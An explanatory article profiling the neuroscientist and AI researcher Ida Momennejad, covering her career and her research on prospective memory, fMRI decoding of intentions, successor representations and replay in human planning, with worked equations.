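# Ida Momennejad: a scientific career from human memory research to Microsoft Research

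## Education, posts and collaborators

Ida Momennejad is a cognitive neuroscientist and AI researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Momennejad studied software engineering and philosophy of science before moving into neuroscience, and worked in Berlin, at Princeton and at Columbia before joining Microsoft. Most of Momennejad's research is about how minds use memory to prepare for what comes next. The doctoral work was on delayed intentions, which are decisions a person must remember until it is time to carry them out. At Princeton, Momennejad helped to develop and test the idea of a predictive map, in which memory stores what tends to follow from each situation. At Microsoft, Momennejad has used cognitive maps, which are internal representations of how places, events or people relate to one another, to test AI systems.

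### Tehran, Utrecht and Berlin

Momennejad took a bachelor's degree in software engineering in Tehran and then a master's in the philosophy of science at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The published biographies don't name the Tehran university or give the year of either degree. The Haynes lab's page on Momennejad, a former doctoral student there, lists the thesis subjects. The Tehran thesis was about whether computers can think, an unusual topic for an engineering degree. Momennejad has since returned to that question in narrower, testable forms. The Utrecht thesis was about free will and neuroscience.

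That second topic may have led Momennejad to the Berlin laboratory of John-Dylan Haynes, the neuroscientist who supervised the doctorate, though Momennejad's biographies don't explain the choice. Haynes was already at the centre of an argument about free will. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and colleagues had reported that brain activity predicted which of two buttons a person would press, several seconds before the person felt they had decided. The predictions were only modestly better than chance, and philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute what they imply.

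Momennejad earned a doctorate from Humboldt University in Berlin and did the research at the city's Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience. NEW INC, the New Museum's incubator for creative work in New York, dates the Berlin years from 2008 to 2013 in its profile *Ida Momennejad*, and the Haynes lab also gives 2013 as the year of completion. The doctoral topic was "Decomposing the neurocognitive architecture of future intentions". Momennejad studied how the brain keeps track of what a person plans to do, and when, while the person is busy with something else.

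The main instrument was functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which a scanner can detect because oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties. Each image divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, typically two or three millimetres on a side. Each cube holds an enormous number of nerve cells, so fMRI cannot show single cells. It shows fairly well where activity changes but only roughly when, because the blood response peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it. Haynes's group specialised in decoding, a method for getting more information from these images. The researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell from the pattern across many cubes what a person has in mind.

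The most important region for the doctorate was the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, which plays a large role in planning and control. People with damage there can sometimes describe a plan correctly but fail to carry it out. The anterior prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of this region, was a natural place to look for intentions that people plan to act on later.

Haynes co-wrote both main papers from Momennejad's doctorate, published in 2012 and 2013. The other Berlin collaborators were Carlo Reverberi, David Wisniewski and Thorsten Kahnt. All five co-wrote a paper on how the brain links tasks to rewards, which came out in 2016, three years after Momennejad had left.

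### Princeton

*Ida Momennejad*, an entry in the user-edited academic family tree Neurotree, lists Kenneth Norman, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen as Momennejad's postdoctoral mentors at Princeton from 2013, and Nathaniel Daw from 2015. The entry is weak evidence by itself, but Momennejad went on to publish with all four. Norman builds computational models of human memory. Cohen and Botvinick had both worked on cognitive control, the ability to keep behaviour in line with a goal, and Daw studies how people and animals learn from reward. Neurotree gives no end dates for these appointments, but the next post began in May 2019, so the Princeton period probably lasted between five and six years, the longest stay anywhere before Microsoft.

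The work there took on two new subjects. One was the hippocampus, a curved structure deep inside the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. Its importance for memory became clear after 1953, when a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and learn new motor skills, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one place. The hippocampus thus seemed to support both memory for events and navigation, and much of the field has since tried to explain why the same structure would support both.

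The other was reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward which actions to choose. In its standard mathematical form, a learner moves between states (situations), picks an action in each, and sometimes receives a reward. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning is both a branch of AI and a theory of behaviour. The two have been close since 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine cells in the brain signal the difference between the reward a learner expected and the reward it received, a quantity that one family of learning algorithms also uses. This shared mathematics largely explains how a memory researcher could later take a post in reinforcement learning at a software company without changing subject.

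Both subjects draw on the older idea of a "cognitive map", a term the American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced in 1948 in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Many psychologists of the time held that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, each strengthened by reward. Tolman and Charles Honzik had published evidence in 1930 that did not fit this view. One group of their rats found food at the end of the maze every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group explored the same maze for ten days without food and improved much less. When the second group was given food on the eleventh day, its errors fell almost at once to the level of the group that had always been fed. The rats had evidently learned the layout before they had any reason to use it. Tolman concluded that they had something like a map, which also let them work out routes they had never taken.

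O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that this map is in the hippocampus. (Nadel later edited, with Sara Aronowitz, the Oxford volume *Space, Time, and Memory*, to which Momennejad contributed a chapter.) Tolman's rats are hard to explain in terms of reinforcement learning. A learner that stores only which actions have led to reward has nothing to store in a maze without food. Working out every consequence from a full model of the maze would let a learner do what the rats did, but it takes a lot of computation. Momennejad's best-known Princeton work tested a compromise called the successor representation, which is a stored prediction of how often each future state will follow from the present one.

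Besides Daw and Botvinick, Momennejad's main collaborators on that work were Evan Russek and the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman. She studied replay, the reactivation of past experience during rest, with Ross Otto, Daw and Norman. Separately, she and the Princeton psychologist Alin Coman studied how groups of people who talk to one another come to remember the same things. She also continued to work on her Berlin topic, prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intended action at the right time or on the right cue. In 2020 she published a theory of it with Norman, Cohen and others.

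### Columbia

Joshua Jacobs, the head of the Columbia laboratory where Momennejad worked, lists Momennejad as a postdoctoral research fellow from May 2019 to June 2020 in *Joshua Jacobs, Ph.D*, a curriculum vitae last updated in December 2023. Momennejad describes the same post as associate researcher in the Department of Biomedical Engineering. Deep RL Course's lecturer profile, *Ida Momennejad*, gives the laboratory's name as the Electrophysiology, Memory, and Navigation Lab. Jacobs's dates show that Columbia came after Princeton, though the profile's wording could suggest the reverse.

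Jacobs uses electrical brain recordings rather than scans to study how people navigate and remember places. According to Columbia Engineering's *Joshua Jacobs*, the recordings come from epilepsy patients in whom surgeons have placed electrodes deep in the brain. Doctors use the electrodes to find where seizures start, and patients can volunteer for memory and navigation tasks while in hospital. The recordings track electrical activity millisecond by millisecond, which fMRI cannot do, but they cover only people with epilepsy and only the parts of the brain where the electrodes are placed.

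The stay lasted about a year and seems to have been more a transition between posts than the start of a new research programme. Momennejad is not a co-author of any of the 61 peer-reviewed papers in Jacobs's list. Momennejad's papers from 2019 and 2020 mostly continued work with Princeton colleagues.

### Microsoft Research

Momennejad joined Microsoft Research in 2020, most likely in the summer, though no source gives the day or month. According to Jacobs, Momennejad's post at Columbia ended in June 2020 and the next employer was Microsoft Research. Sterrett (2020), writing that autumn for the University of Washington's computational neuroscience centre, lists Microsoft Research as Momennejad's affiliation.

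The promotion from senior to principal researcher is harder to date. Momennejad's profile on Microsoft's website, *Ida Momennejad*, has the heading "Principal Researcher in Reinforcement Learning" but begins "I am a Senior Researcher". Most likely, someone updated the heading but not the text, which also gives an outdated list of co-hosts for a discussion series. The earliest dated use of the higher title is in HKW's *Ida Momennejad* (2025), a biography from May 2025 by the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, but the promotion could have come years earlier.

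*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026), a preprint dated June 17, lists Microsoft Research NYC as Momennejad's affiliation. This is the latest dated evidence of the post, so it is reasonable to presume, though unconfirmed, that Momennejad still held it at the end of 2026.

Momennejad's main collaborators changed after the move to Microsoft. In the first years they included colleagues there: Katja Hofmann and Sam Devlin, who work on AI for video games, and John Langford, a reinforcement learning researcher in New York. With Hofmann's group, Momennejad studied whether people can tell a human player's movements through a game from a program's. From 2023 Momennejad's work turned to large language models, AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language. Hosein Hasanbeig and Felipe Vieira Frujeri shared first authorship with Momennejad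 on CogEval, a procedure for testing a cognitive ability in such models with many controlled tasks. Taylor Webb has been the main collaborator on designing systems that plan, and Oliver Eberle and Samuel Lippl on studying the steps by which language models reason. Roberta Raileanu, the co-author of the 2026 preprint, works at Google DeepMind. With a group around Clément Moulin-Frier and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer in France, Momennejad has continued the research on groups from the Princeton years, now with artificial learners instead of people.

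### Public work, teaching and art

Momennejad's most visible public project is The Learning Salon, an online discussion series about learning in brains and machines, started in September 2020 with John Krakauer and Joshua Vogelstein, both of Johns Hopkins University. Momennejad, Krakauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Learning Salon* that they wanted to reverse the proportions of an ordinary seminar, so the guest spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and about two hours of discussion followed. A recurring question was whether human intelligence differs from that of animals and machines in kind or only in degree. The organisers counted an average of 222 live viewers per session and 311 later views on YouTube, which is a better figure than Sterrett's estimate of around 1,000 attendees. By August 2021 they had held 36 sessions. They reported that 43.8% of speakers were women and 15.6% were people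 of colour, and called the second figure an area for improvement. World Wide's *Topic*, a listing of online seminars, has 47 sessions up to June 24, 2022, with Daw, Hofmann and Langford among the guests. That list must be incomplete, since it has only 32 sessions for the period in which the organisers counted 36. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and the Salon's third guest, became a co-host at some later point, as Momennejad's personal website, *Ida Momennejad*, names Krakauer and Mitchell and no longer Vogelstein. It is unclear whether the Salon has met recently, though some biographies still describe it as a weekly event.

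At Princeton, Momennejad taught an introduction to cognitive neuroscience with Botvinick and a mathematics course with Carlos Brody. Each August from 2017 to 2019, Momennejad also lectured at Methods in Neuroscience at Dartmouth, a summer school whose 2019 theme was cognitive maps, and in 2020 taught Python programming to people who had been in prison, in a course at Columbia's Center for Justice. Momennejad has been a mentor and juror at NEW INC and a juror for a digital art festival in Tehran. The work with artists, usually as scientific co-creator, narrator or writer, goes back to the Berlin years. It includes *Seeing with eyes closed*, a project with the visual artist Ivana Franke that they presented at the Deutsche Guggenheim in Berlin; a film with Azin Feyzabadi; and performances with the choreographers Luise Wagner and Jess Curtis. NEW INC also mentions two books in progress, a speculative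 novel and a work of nonfiction about memory and war.

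## Delayed intentions: the doctoral research in Berlin

Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as posting a package after work. It differs from memory of the past mainly in what prompts recall. If a colleague asks what you did yesterday, the question prompts you to remember. With prospective memory, you have to start the retrieval unprompted, as Ball and colleagues (2022) explain in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory*. Prospective memory also differs from working memory, which keeps a small amount of information active for immediate use, such as a phone number while you dial it. Nobody can rehearse "post the package" for eight hours and also do a day's work, so the plan has to leave working memory and be retrieved later.

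Psychologists call a task event-based if the cue is something in the world, such as the sight of the post office, and time-based if the person has to do something at a certain time, such as leave the desk at five. They also distinguish occupied delays, in which the person is busy with something else, from task-free delays, in which the person only waits. Most delays in ordinary life are occupied.

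### Reading an intention from brain images

The Berlin work built on an experiment that Haynes published the year before Momennejad arrived. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people to decide privately, on each trial, whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds the numbers appeared, followed two seconds later by four answers. One was right for addition, one for subtraction and two were wrong, so each person's answer revealed their earlier choice. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

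The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two intentions apart from the delay activity alone:

1. Each person did eight scanning runs. For each run, the researchers estimated how strongly every small cube of the image responded while the person was waiting to add, and how strongly while waiting to subtract.
2. They picked one cube and took all its neighbours within a distance of three cubes, a ball of about 120. This gave two lists of about 120 numbers per run, one for each intention.
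3. They gave the classifier the lists from seven runs, with the correct labels. The classifier learned a weight $w_i$ for each cube and a constant $b$, so that the score $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N + b$ came out positive for one intention and negative for the other. Here $x_i$ is the response of cube $i$.
4. They tested it on the two lists from the eighth run. They repeated this until every run had been the test run once, which made 16 predictions per person.
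5. They moved to the next cube and started again, and so built up a map of where the classifier did well.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the best location, in the medial prefrontal cortex (the part near the brain's midline), accuracy averaged 71%, or a little over 11 of the 16 predictions. One person could get at least 11 right by luck about one time in ten, so the evidence is the consistency across the eight people. The 71% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the highest value on a map with many locations.

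Overall activity in this region was the same for both intentions, so the information was in the pattern of activity. The information was present there only during the delay. Once people started calculating, the classifier failed in this region and succeeded in one further back.

However, people had nothing else to do during these delays, so they could just keep "add" in mind for a few seconds, which is closer to working memory than to remembering a package. Momennejad's doctoral experiments included delays in which people were busy.

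### What and when

The first of the two main doctoral papers, *Human anterior prefrontal cortex encodes the "what" and "when" of future intentions* (2012), used a time-based task. Almost all imaging research on prospective memory had used event-based tasks, according to a later study, *How do we process event-based and time-based intentions in the brain?* Momennejad and Haynes kept participants busy with another task during the delay, and participants had to switch to the intended task on their own when they judged that the time had come.

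Momennejad and Haynes used the same decoding method with different labels to find out which task a person intended to do next and when they intended to do it. Patterns in the anterior prefrontal cortex contained both kinds of information while people were still busy. The information about the task and the timing came from different places within this region, which suggests that the brain stores a plan in parts. The timing result is harder to interpret, because someone who means to act soon may feel more urgency, or attend more closely to the time, than someone who means to act later. A classifier could in principle detect that difference instead of the planned time itself.

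Momennejad and Haynes (2013), in *Encoding of Prospective Tasks in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, compared the two kinds of delay directly. This time the task was event-based, and people remembered the same future tasks over occupied and task-free delays. The results depended on the region:

| Region | Occupied delay | Task-free delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (front, towards the side) | Intention decoded | Intention decoded |
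| Rostromedial prefrontal cortex (front, near the midline) | Intention decoded | Not among the regions reported |
| Regions further back, including the anterior cingulate cortex, supplementary motor area and precuneus | Not among the regions reported | Intention decoded |

Near the midline, the information was further forward when people were busy and further back when they were not. Momennejad and Haynes concluded that the rostromedial region may have a special role when the delay is demanding, while the rostrolateral region encodes future intentions whatever the load. This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, since two experiments can find the same kind of intention in different places if one left people idle and the other kept them busy.

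### Studies that point the other way

Task load does not explain every difference. Sam Gilbert of University College London, a co-author of the 2007 experiment, published a study in 2011 in which he could not decode the content of intentions from the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. His 32 participants saw a stream of words or pictures and judged whether each one matched the item two places earlier. Occasionally a coloured border marked an item, and participants had to press a different button if that item came up again. The main task was evidently distracting enough, because they managed this only 67% of the time even though the average delay was under 11 seconds.

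The rostrolateral region was more active while people held an intention. Gilbert then tried to decode whether they were waiting for a word or a picture and, in the 16 people who had two possible responses, which finger they would have to use. He could decode both from other parts of the brain but not from this region. He could still tell from this region whether a person was holding an intention, so the method was not simply too weak to work there. He proposed that the region supports memory for intentions without storing their content, by interacting with regions further back that do. This fits evidence that some people with frontal damage do better when they hear a beep that reminds them only that they have something to do.

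This appears to directly contradict the 2013 paper. A difference in load cannot explain the conflict, because Gilbert's delays were occupied and Momennejad and Haynes decoded intentions from the rostrolateral region in both conditions. The name refers to somewhat different areas in the two papers, however. Momennejad and Haynes used it for Brodmann area 46 (the numbers come from a standard map of the brain's outer layer), whereas Gilbert used it for the outer side of area 10, which is further forward. The activity he found there spread into area 46, so the anatomical difference explains the conflict at most partly. The intentions differed too. Gilbert decoded an expected item and a finger movement, while the Berlin group decoded which task a person would do, and Gilbert suggested that different regions may represent these aspects of an intention. The studies agree better near the midline,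 where Gilbert could decode the expected cue from the medial rostral prefrontal cortex, much as Momennejad and Haynes decoded tasks there during occupied delays.

A time-based study seems to conflict with the 2012 paper. In *Neural Mechanisms of Time-Based Prospective Memory*, Oksanen, Waldum and colleagues (2014) scanned people who had to press a button after exactly three or four minutes while doing a demanding memory task. They could call up a hidden clock whenever they liked. The anterior prefrontal cortex showed no sustained increase in activity, only a brief one shortly before people checked the clock. Oksanen and colleagues concluded that people check the time every so often and return to their work in between, rather than watching it continuously.

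The study came out after both doctoral papers and conflicts with them less than it appears to. Oksanen and colleagues measured how active a region was, but Haynes's 2007 experiment had already found that a region can encode which of two intentions a person holds without any difference in overall activity. The tasks also differed, since a person who can check a clock has less need to track time internally. Brain activity varies between event-based tasks too. In *Dissociable Neural Routes to Successful Prospective Memory* (2013), one task produced sustained activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex and another produced only brief activity in other regions. These differences are a reason not to expect a single neural signature for all delayed intentions.

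### What decoding can show

If a classifier does slightly better than chance, and does so reliably across people, the brain images contain some information about the intention. This does not mean that anyone could read a particular person's plans. Even at 71% accuracy, the classifier is wrong nearly three times in ten, on a choice between two options that the researchers fixed in advance. Low accuracy also doesn't mean that the brain itself represents the plan poorly, because fMRI blurs together the activity of many cells. For the same reason, a failure to decode is weak evidence that the information is absent, as Gilbert acknowledged about his own result.

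A more awkward problem is that the classifier may have learned to detect differences in difficulty. Discover's *fMRI*, a magazine article on a paper by Todd and colleagues, explains their point that pattern decoding shows only that activity differs between conditions in most people's brains. Suppose some people find subtraction harder than addition and others find the reverse. The difference in difficulty disappears in the group average, but researchers train the classifier on each person separately, so it can still use difficulty to tell the two tasks apart. The equal overall activity in the 2007 experiment therefore doesn't fully rule out difficulty as an explanation.

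The patterns may also be specific to the context. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (2023), a classifier trained in one context could predict people's intentions in that context even when their reasons for acting changed, but it failed in a different context. The evidence that the patterns had nothing in common across contexts was only anecdotal to moderate, but the result is a reason for caution about any general code for intentions. Even a pattern that reflects the plan might play no part in remembering it. To find out, researchers would have to disrupt activity in the region and see whether people forget.

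### When to keep a plan in mind

The imaging papers were mostly about where the brain encodes an intention. Momennejad later studied how a person ought to remember one. *Rational use of episodic and working memory* (Momennejad, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues, 2020) presents a normative model, which works out the best possible behaviour for someone with imperfect memory and perception. Besides Norman and Cohen, the co-authors included Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis from the University of Michigan.

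The model does a standard laboratory task in which a person judges whether a word belongs to a category, for example whether a cat is an animal, and must press another button if the word contains the syllable "tor", as "tortoise" does. People who have to watch for a target make the category judgments more slowly, even on words that contain no target. The slowdown is greater with more targets to remember. It is also greater for a syllable than for a whole word, because the category judgment already requires people to read the word but not normally to examine its syllables.

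In the model, each look at a word yields a noisy sample of its features. The model combines the samples with what it has stored in working memory and in episodic memory, the long-term memory for particular events. After each sample it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{samples, memory}) \propto P(\text{new sample} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier samples, memory})$$

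It then has four options: report a target, answer yes to the category question, answer no, or take another sample and risk missing the deadline. It chooses the option with the highest expected reward, and learns through reinforcement learning how much another sample is worth.

The choice with the highest expected reward is often not the likeliest to be correct. In the basic simulations a right or wrong category answer earned +1 or −1, catching or missing a target +10 or −10, and a false alarm −10. Let $p$ be the probability that a target is present, and suppose the model is otherwise certain of the category answer. Leaving aside the option to keep looking, reporting a target is better when

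$$10p - 10(1-p) > (1-p) - 10p$$

which is true once $p$ is above about 0.35. If the stakes for catching or missing a target rise to 30, the threshold falls to about 0.15. The model thus has good reason to look longer before it dismisses the possibility of a target, and that makes its category answers slower.

In the model, responses slow even when working memory does not hold the target. Slower responses are therefore poor evidence, by themselves, that a person is rehearsing a plan, although they are often taken as a sign that the intention uses up attention or working memory.

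The model relies more on whichever memory is less noisy to hold the plan. Working memory gets noisier as it fills up, so a demanding main task favors recalling the plan later from episodic memory. Episodic memory gets noisier when it contains similar past plans, which are easy to confuse with the current one. Someone with an easy task and many similar errands should therefore keep today's errand in mind, while someone with a hard task and one distinctive errand should rely on remembering it when they see the post office.

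This account is sensible, but the 2020 simulations tested it only partly. Momennejad and colleagues reproduced the effects of the number, type and importance of targets on speed or accuracy, matching the general shape of the human results but not the exact values. They did not simulate the 2016 experiment by Lewis-Peacock, Cohen and Norman that had most directly pushed people towards one kind of memory or the other. The model also predicted that people with a larger working memory would answer the main task faster, but the study it was meant to match found no such difference.

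The model suggests why the brain might handle the same intention differently in different conditions. If a busy delay makes working memory less reliable, people should change how they remember, and the shift between brain regions in the 2013 imaging paper could partly reflect such a change. Momennejad and colleagues did not test this, but they proposed applying the model to existing scans to separate the contribution of the prefrontal cortex, which they linked to working memory, from that of the hippocampus, which they linked to episodic memory. The simulations also covered only event-based tasks, so they reveal little about how people remember when to act.

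## Predictive maps, replay and shared memory: Princeton and Columbia

In the Berlin experiments, people had to remember a plan they already had. At Princeton, Momennejad studied how people use memory to make a plan, and how much of the planning they do before they have to choose. Reinforcement learning has two standard answers to the second question, and the successor representation lies between them.

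### Model-free, model-based and in between

A model-free learner stores one number for each state, its estimate of the total reward to come. After each step it adjusts that number:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the stored value of the state $s$ that the learner has just left, $r$ is the reward it received and $s'$ is the state it reached. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the prediction error that Schultz, Dayan and Montague linked to dopamine. Choosing is quick because the learner only compares stored values, but those values don't record where the reward comes from. If a reward at the end of a long path changes, the learner has to travel the whole path again, usually several times, before the value at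 the start is right.

A model-based learner stores which states follow which and what reward each one brings, and works out the values when it has to choose. It can immediately use any change it knows about, but the computation grows fast with the number of steps it looks ahead. With two actions in every state, there are 1,024 ten-step paths.

In the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, the learner stores its expected visits to future states, with later visits counting for less, and keeps the rewards separate. In matrix form,

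$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}, \qquad V = MR$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ of $T$ is the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, given how the learner usually behaves. $T^2$ gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it counts the present state as a visit. $M$ is the successor representation, $R$ lists the reward in each state and $V$ lists the values. To value a state, the learner multiplies the expected visits to each future state by the reward there and adds the results. *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines* (Momennejad, 2024) compares this to baking in advance what a model-based learner has to prepare at the moment of choice.

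The learner doesn't need to know $T$. It can learn $M$ from experience with nearly the same rule that a model-free learner uses for values:

$$M(s) \leftarrow M(s) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s') - M(s)\,]$$

$M(s)$ is the row of $M$ for state $s$, and $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a list with a 1 for state $s$ and zeros for all other states. Under this rule, a row changes only when the learner passes through its state, which leads to a characteristic mistake.

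Suppose state 1 always leads to state 3 and then 5, while state 2 always leads to 4 and then 6. State 5 brings a reward of 10, state 6 a reward of 1, and both end the game. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the row of $M$ for state 1 has 1 for state 1, 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 5. The value of state 1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the value of state 2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. All three learners prefer to start in state 1.

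Each learner then starts from states 3 and 4, without going back to 1 or 2, and discovers a change. In one version, the two rewards have traded places. In the other, the rewards stay where they were, but state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 to 5. In both versions, state 2 is now the better starting state.

| Learner | Start it prefers after the rewards are swapped | Start it prefers after the links are swapped |
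|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Successor representation | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

The model-free learner corrects its values for states 3 and 4, but its values for states 1 and 2 stay at 8.1 and 0.81. When the rewards are swapped, the successor learner multiplies its old predictions by the new rewards and gets the correct values, 0.81 for state 1 and 8.1 for state 2. After the links change, though, its row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so it keeps valuing state 1 at 8.1 until it takes that path again.

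### Do people make this mistake?

Most of the earlier evidence for model-based planning came from tasks in which only the rewards change. The successor representation can also solve these tasks, so they can't distinguish it from model-based planning. In 2017 Momennejad, Russek and colleagues published two experiments that also changed the links between states.

The first used the two chains from the example, with a picture for each state. The researchers analysed data from 58 people, who each played 20 games. In the first phase of a game, people watched both chains and learned which one led to the larger reward. They made no moves, but had to say whether each picture showed a face, a scene or an object, to check their attention. In the second phase, they saw only the later steps of the chains. The rewards were swapped in eight games, the links changed in another eight, and nothing changed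 in the other four. People then rated which of the two starting pictures they preferred.

Participants shifted their preference towards the newly better starting point after both kinds of change, but shifted further after a change in rewards. In the unchanged games their preferences stayed about the same on average, so forgetting cannot explain the result. They were also slowest to answer after a change in links. The difference between the two kinds of change was statistically reliable, but much smaller than the difference between either of them and the unchanged games.

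New links may be harder to learn than new rewards, and the second experiment tested this explanation. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices, leaving 88. Each person guided a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between final rooms that held rewards. Everyone played four games, one for each condition, and made a single test choice from the entrance at the end of each game.

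The new condition raised the reward in the worst final room until it was the best. No link changed, so people only had to learn about a reward. However, they had previously learned to avoid that room, and the successor representation counts visits under the learner's usual behaviour, so its predictions from the entrance would still point to the room people used to choose. If people struggled with changed links only because new links were harder to learn, they should have coped with this change as well as with an ordinary change in rewards. Fewer people switched to the better choice than after an ordinary change in rewards, and the number was not significantly different from that after a change in links.

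None of the three learners fits these results alone. A model-based learner should do equally well after every change, and a successor learner should fail completely when the links change, but people succeeded part of the time. Adding model-free learning to model-based learning doesn't help either, because it weakens the response to both kinds of change equally. A mixture of model-based learning and the successor representation does fit. Suppose people give the model-based values a weight $w$ and the successor values a weight $1 - w$. In the example, the value of state 2 minus that of state 1 begins at −7.29. After the rewards are swapped, both methods give +7.29, a shift of 14.58. After the links are swapped, the model-based method gives +7.29 and the successor method still gives −7.29, so the mixture gives

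$$7.29w - 7.29(1 - w) = 7.29(2w - 1)$$

which is a shift of $14.58w$. People's preferences should therefore move in the right direction after a change in links, but only a fraction $w$ as far as after a change in rewards.

The good fit is weak evidence by itself, since a model with two adjustable numbers could hardly fail to match the averages from the first experiment. The difference between the conditions is stronger evidence, because the other models don't predict it. It is unclear whether each person mixes strategies, because each made only one test choice per condition in the second experiment. A group in which some people recomputed everything and others relied on old predictions would produce the same result.

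The experiments also do not show what other process people combine with the successor representation. People may do some extra model-based computation when they notice that the links have changed, which would explain the slower answers. They may also correct their stored predictions between choices by replaying past experience.

In 2022 William de Cothi and colleagues got a similar result with a very different task. Humans and rats had to find a hidden goal in an open space where barriers kept moving, which repeatedly changed the links between locations. The paths of both species most resembled those of a simulated successor learner, though the humans' paths also had features of model-based planning.

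### Planning with simpler parts

The standard theory assigns dopamine to model-free learning, but experiments had also implicated it in flexible choices that seemed model-based. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) addressed this puzzle by simulating a learner that feeds the rows of $M$ into the ordinary dopamine-like learning rule. It could solve Tolman's maze problem, but it failed when a barrier blocked the usual route, because it discovered the barrier from the neighbouring square and did not correct its predictions for squares further back. No parameter setting removed the failure, so they added two versions of the learner to remedy it. One recomputes $M$ from one-step transitions before each choice, and the other corrects its stored predictions by replaying experience offline. The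 simulations show that a brain could get much of the flexibility of model-based planning from mechanisms it needs anyway. They don't show that the brain works this way, and the basic version needs a lot of memory, because the number of entries in $M$ is the square of the number of states.

### Replay during rest

The replay idea goes back to Dyna, a family of algorithms by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in which a learner updates its values from remembered or simulated experience as well as real experience. Behavioural experiments had already found that what people do during rest periods affects how well they adapt to changed rewards. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for replay in the brain activity of 24 people in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*.

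Participants played a thief looking for money in a building. From a starting picture they chose one of two places, and in each place they chose between two cash registers. Then they practised only in the second-stage places. In half of the games, the rewards there changed so that the other first choice became better. Three 30-second rests interrupted this practice. Finally, participants returned to the starting picture and chose four times, without learning what they had won.

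Because fMRI is too slow to show a rapid sequence of memories, the researchers measured replay indirectly. If the starting picture was a face, the second-stage pictures were scenes, and vice versa. The researchers trained a classifier on separate scans to recognise activity related to faces or scenes. During the rests, they looked for activity matching the category of the starting picture, which people had not seen since the first phase. They left out the first ten seconds of each rest so that lingering responses to the latest pictures would not distort the measure.

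In the games where the rewards had changed, people with more of this activity later switched more consistently to the better first choice (a correlation of 0.54). In the control games the correlation was significantly lower, at −0.13. Activity related to the second-stage pictures did not significantly predict switching, which makes general attentiveness a less likely explanation. With only 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

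Momennejad and colleagues also asked which memories the brain replays. A technique called prioritised sweeping makes a learning program revisit the states that could have led to a surprise. In the brain images, regions including the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia responded to rewards that were better or worse than expected. Stronger responses went with more replay and more switching later. Replay was highest in the first rest period, just after people discovered the new rewards, and then declined.

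The results are correlational, as Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot show that replay caused anyone to change their mind. The measure also detects a category of picture rather than a particular memory, so someone who thought of a different face would produce similar evidence. When the researchers analysed the games separately, the correlation was significant only in those with variable rewards. They suggest that fixed rewards made the problem easy enough to solve without replay, but each half of the data was also small.

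A later study complicates the idea that replay during rest makes people flexible. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields from brain activity quickly enough to follow sequences. The people who adapted most flexibly replayed more while doing the task, while the less flexible ones replayed more during rest and replayed paths they already preferred. The two studies are compatible if replay during rest helps people adapt when it connects a new reward to an earlier choice, as in the Princeton task, but does little for flexibility when it repeats a path they already prefer.

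### Predicting at several time scales

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead a successor representation looks. Each row of $M$ adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ visits if the task never ends, which is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. A single discount factor is not enough for every purpose, because each entry combines how likely a state is with how far away it is. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a state that is certain to come three steps from now has an entry of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, the same as a state that has a 25% chance of coming on the next step and otherwise never comes.

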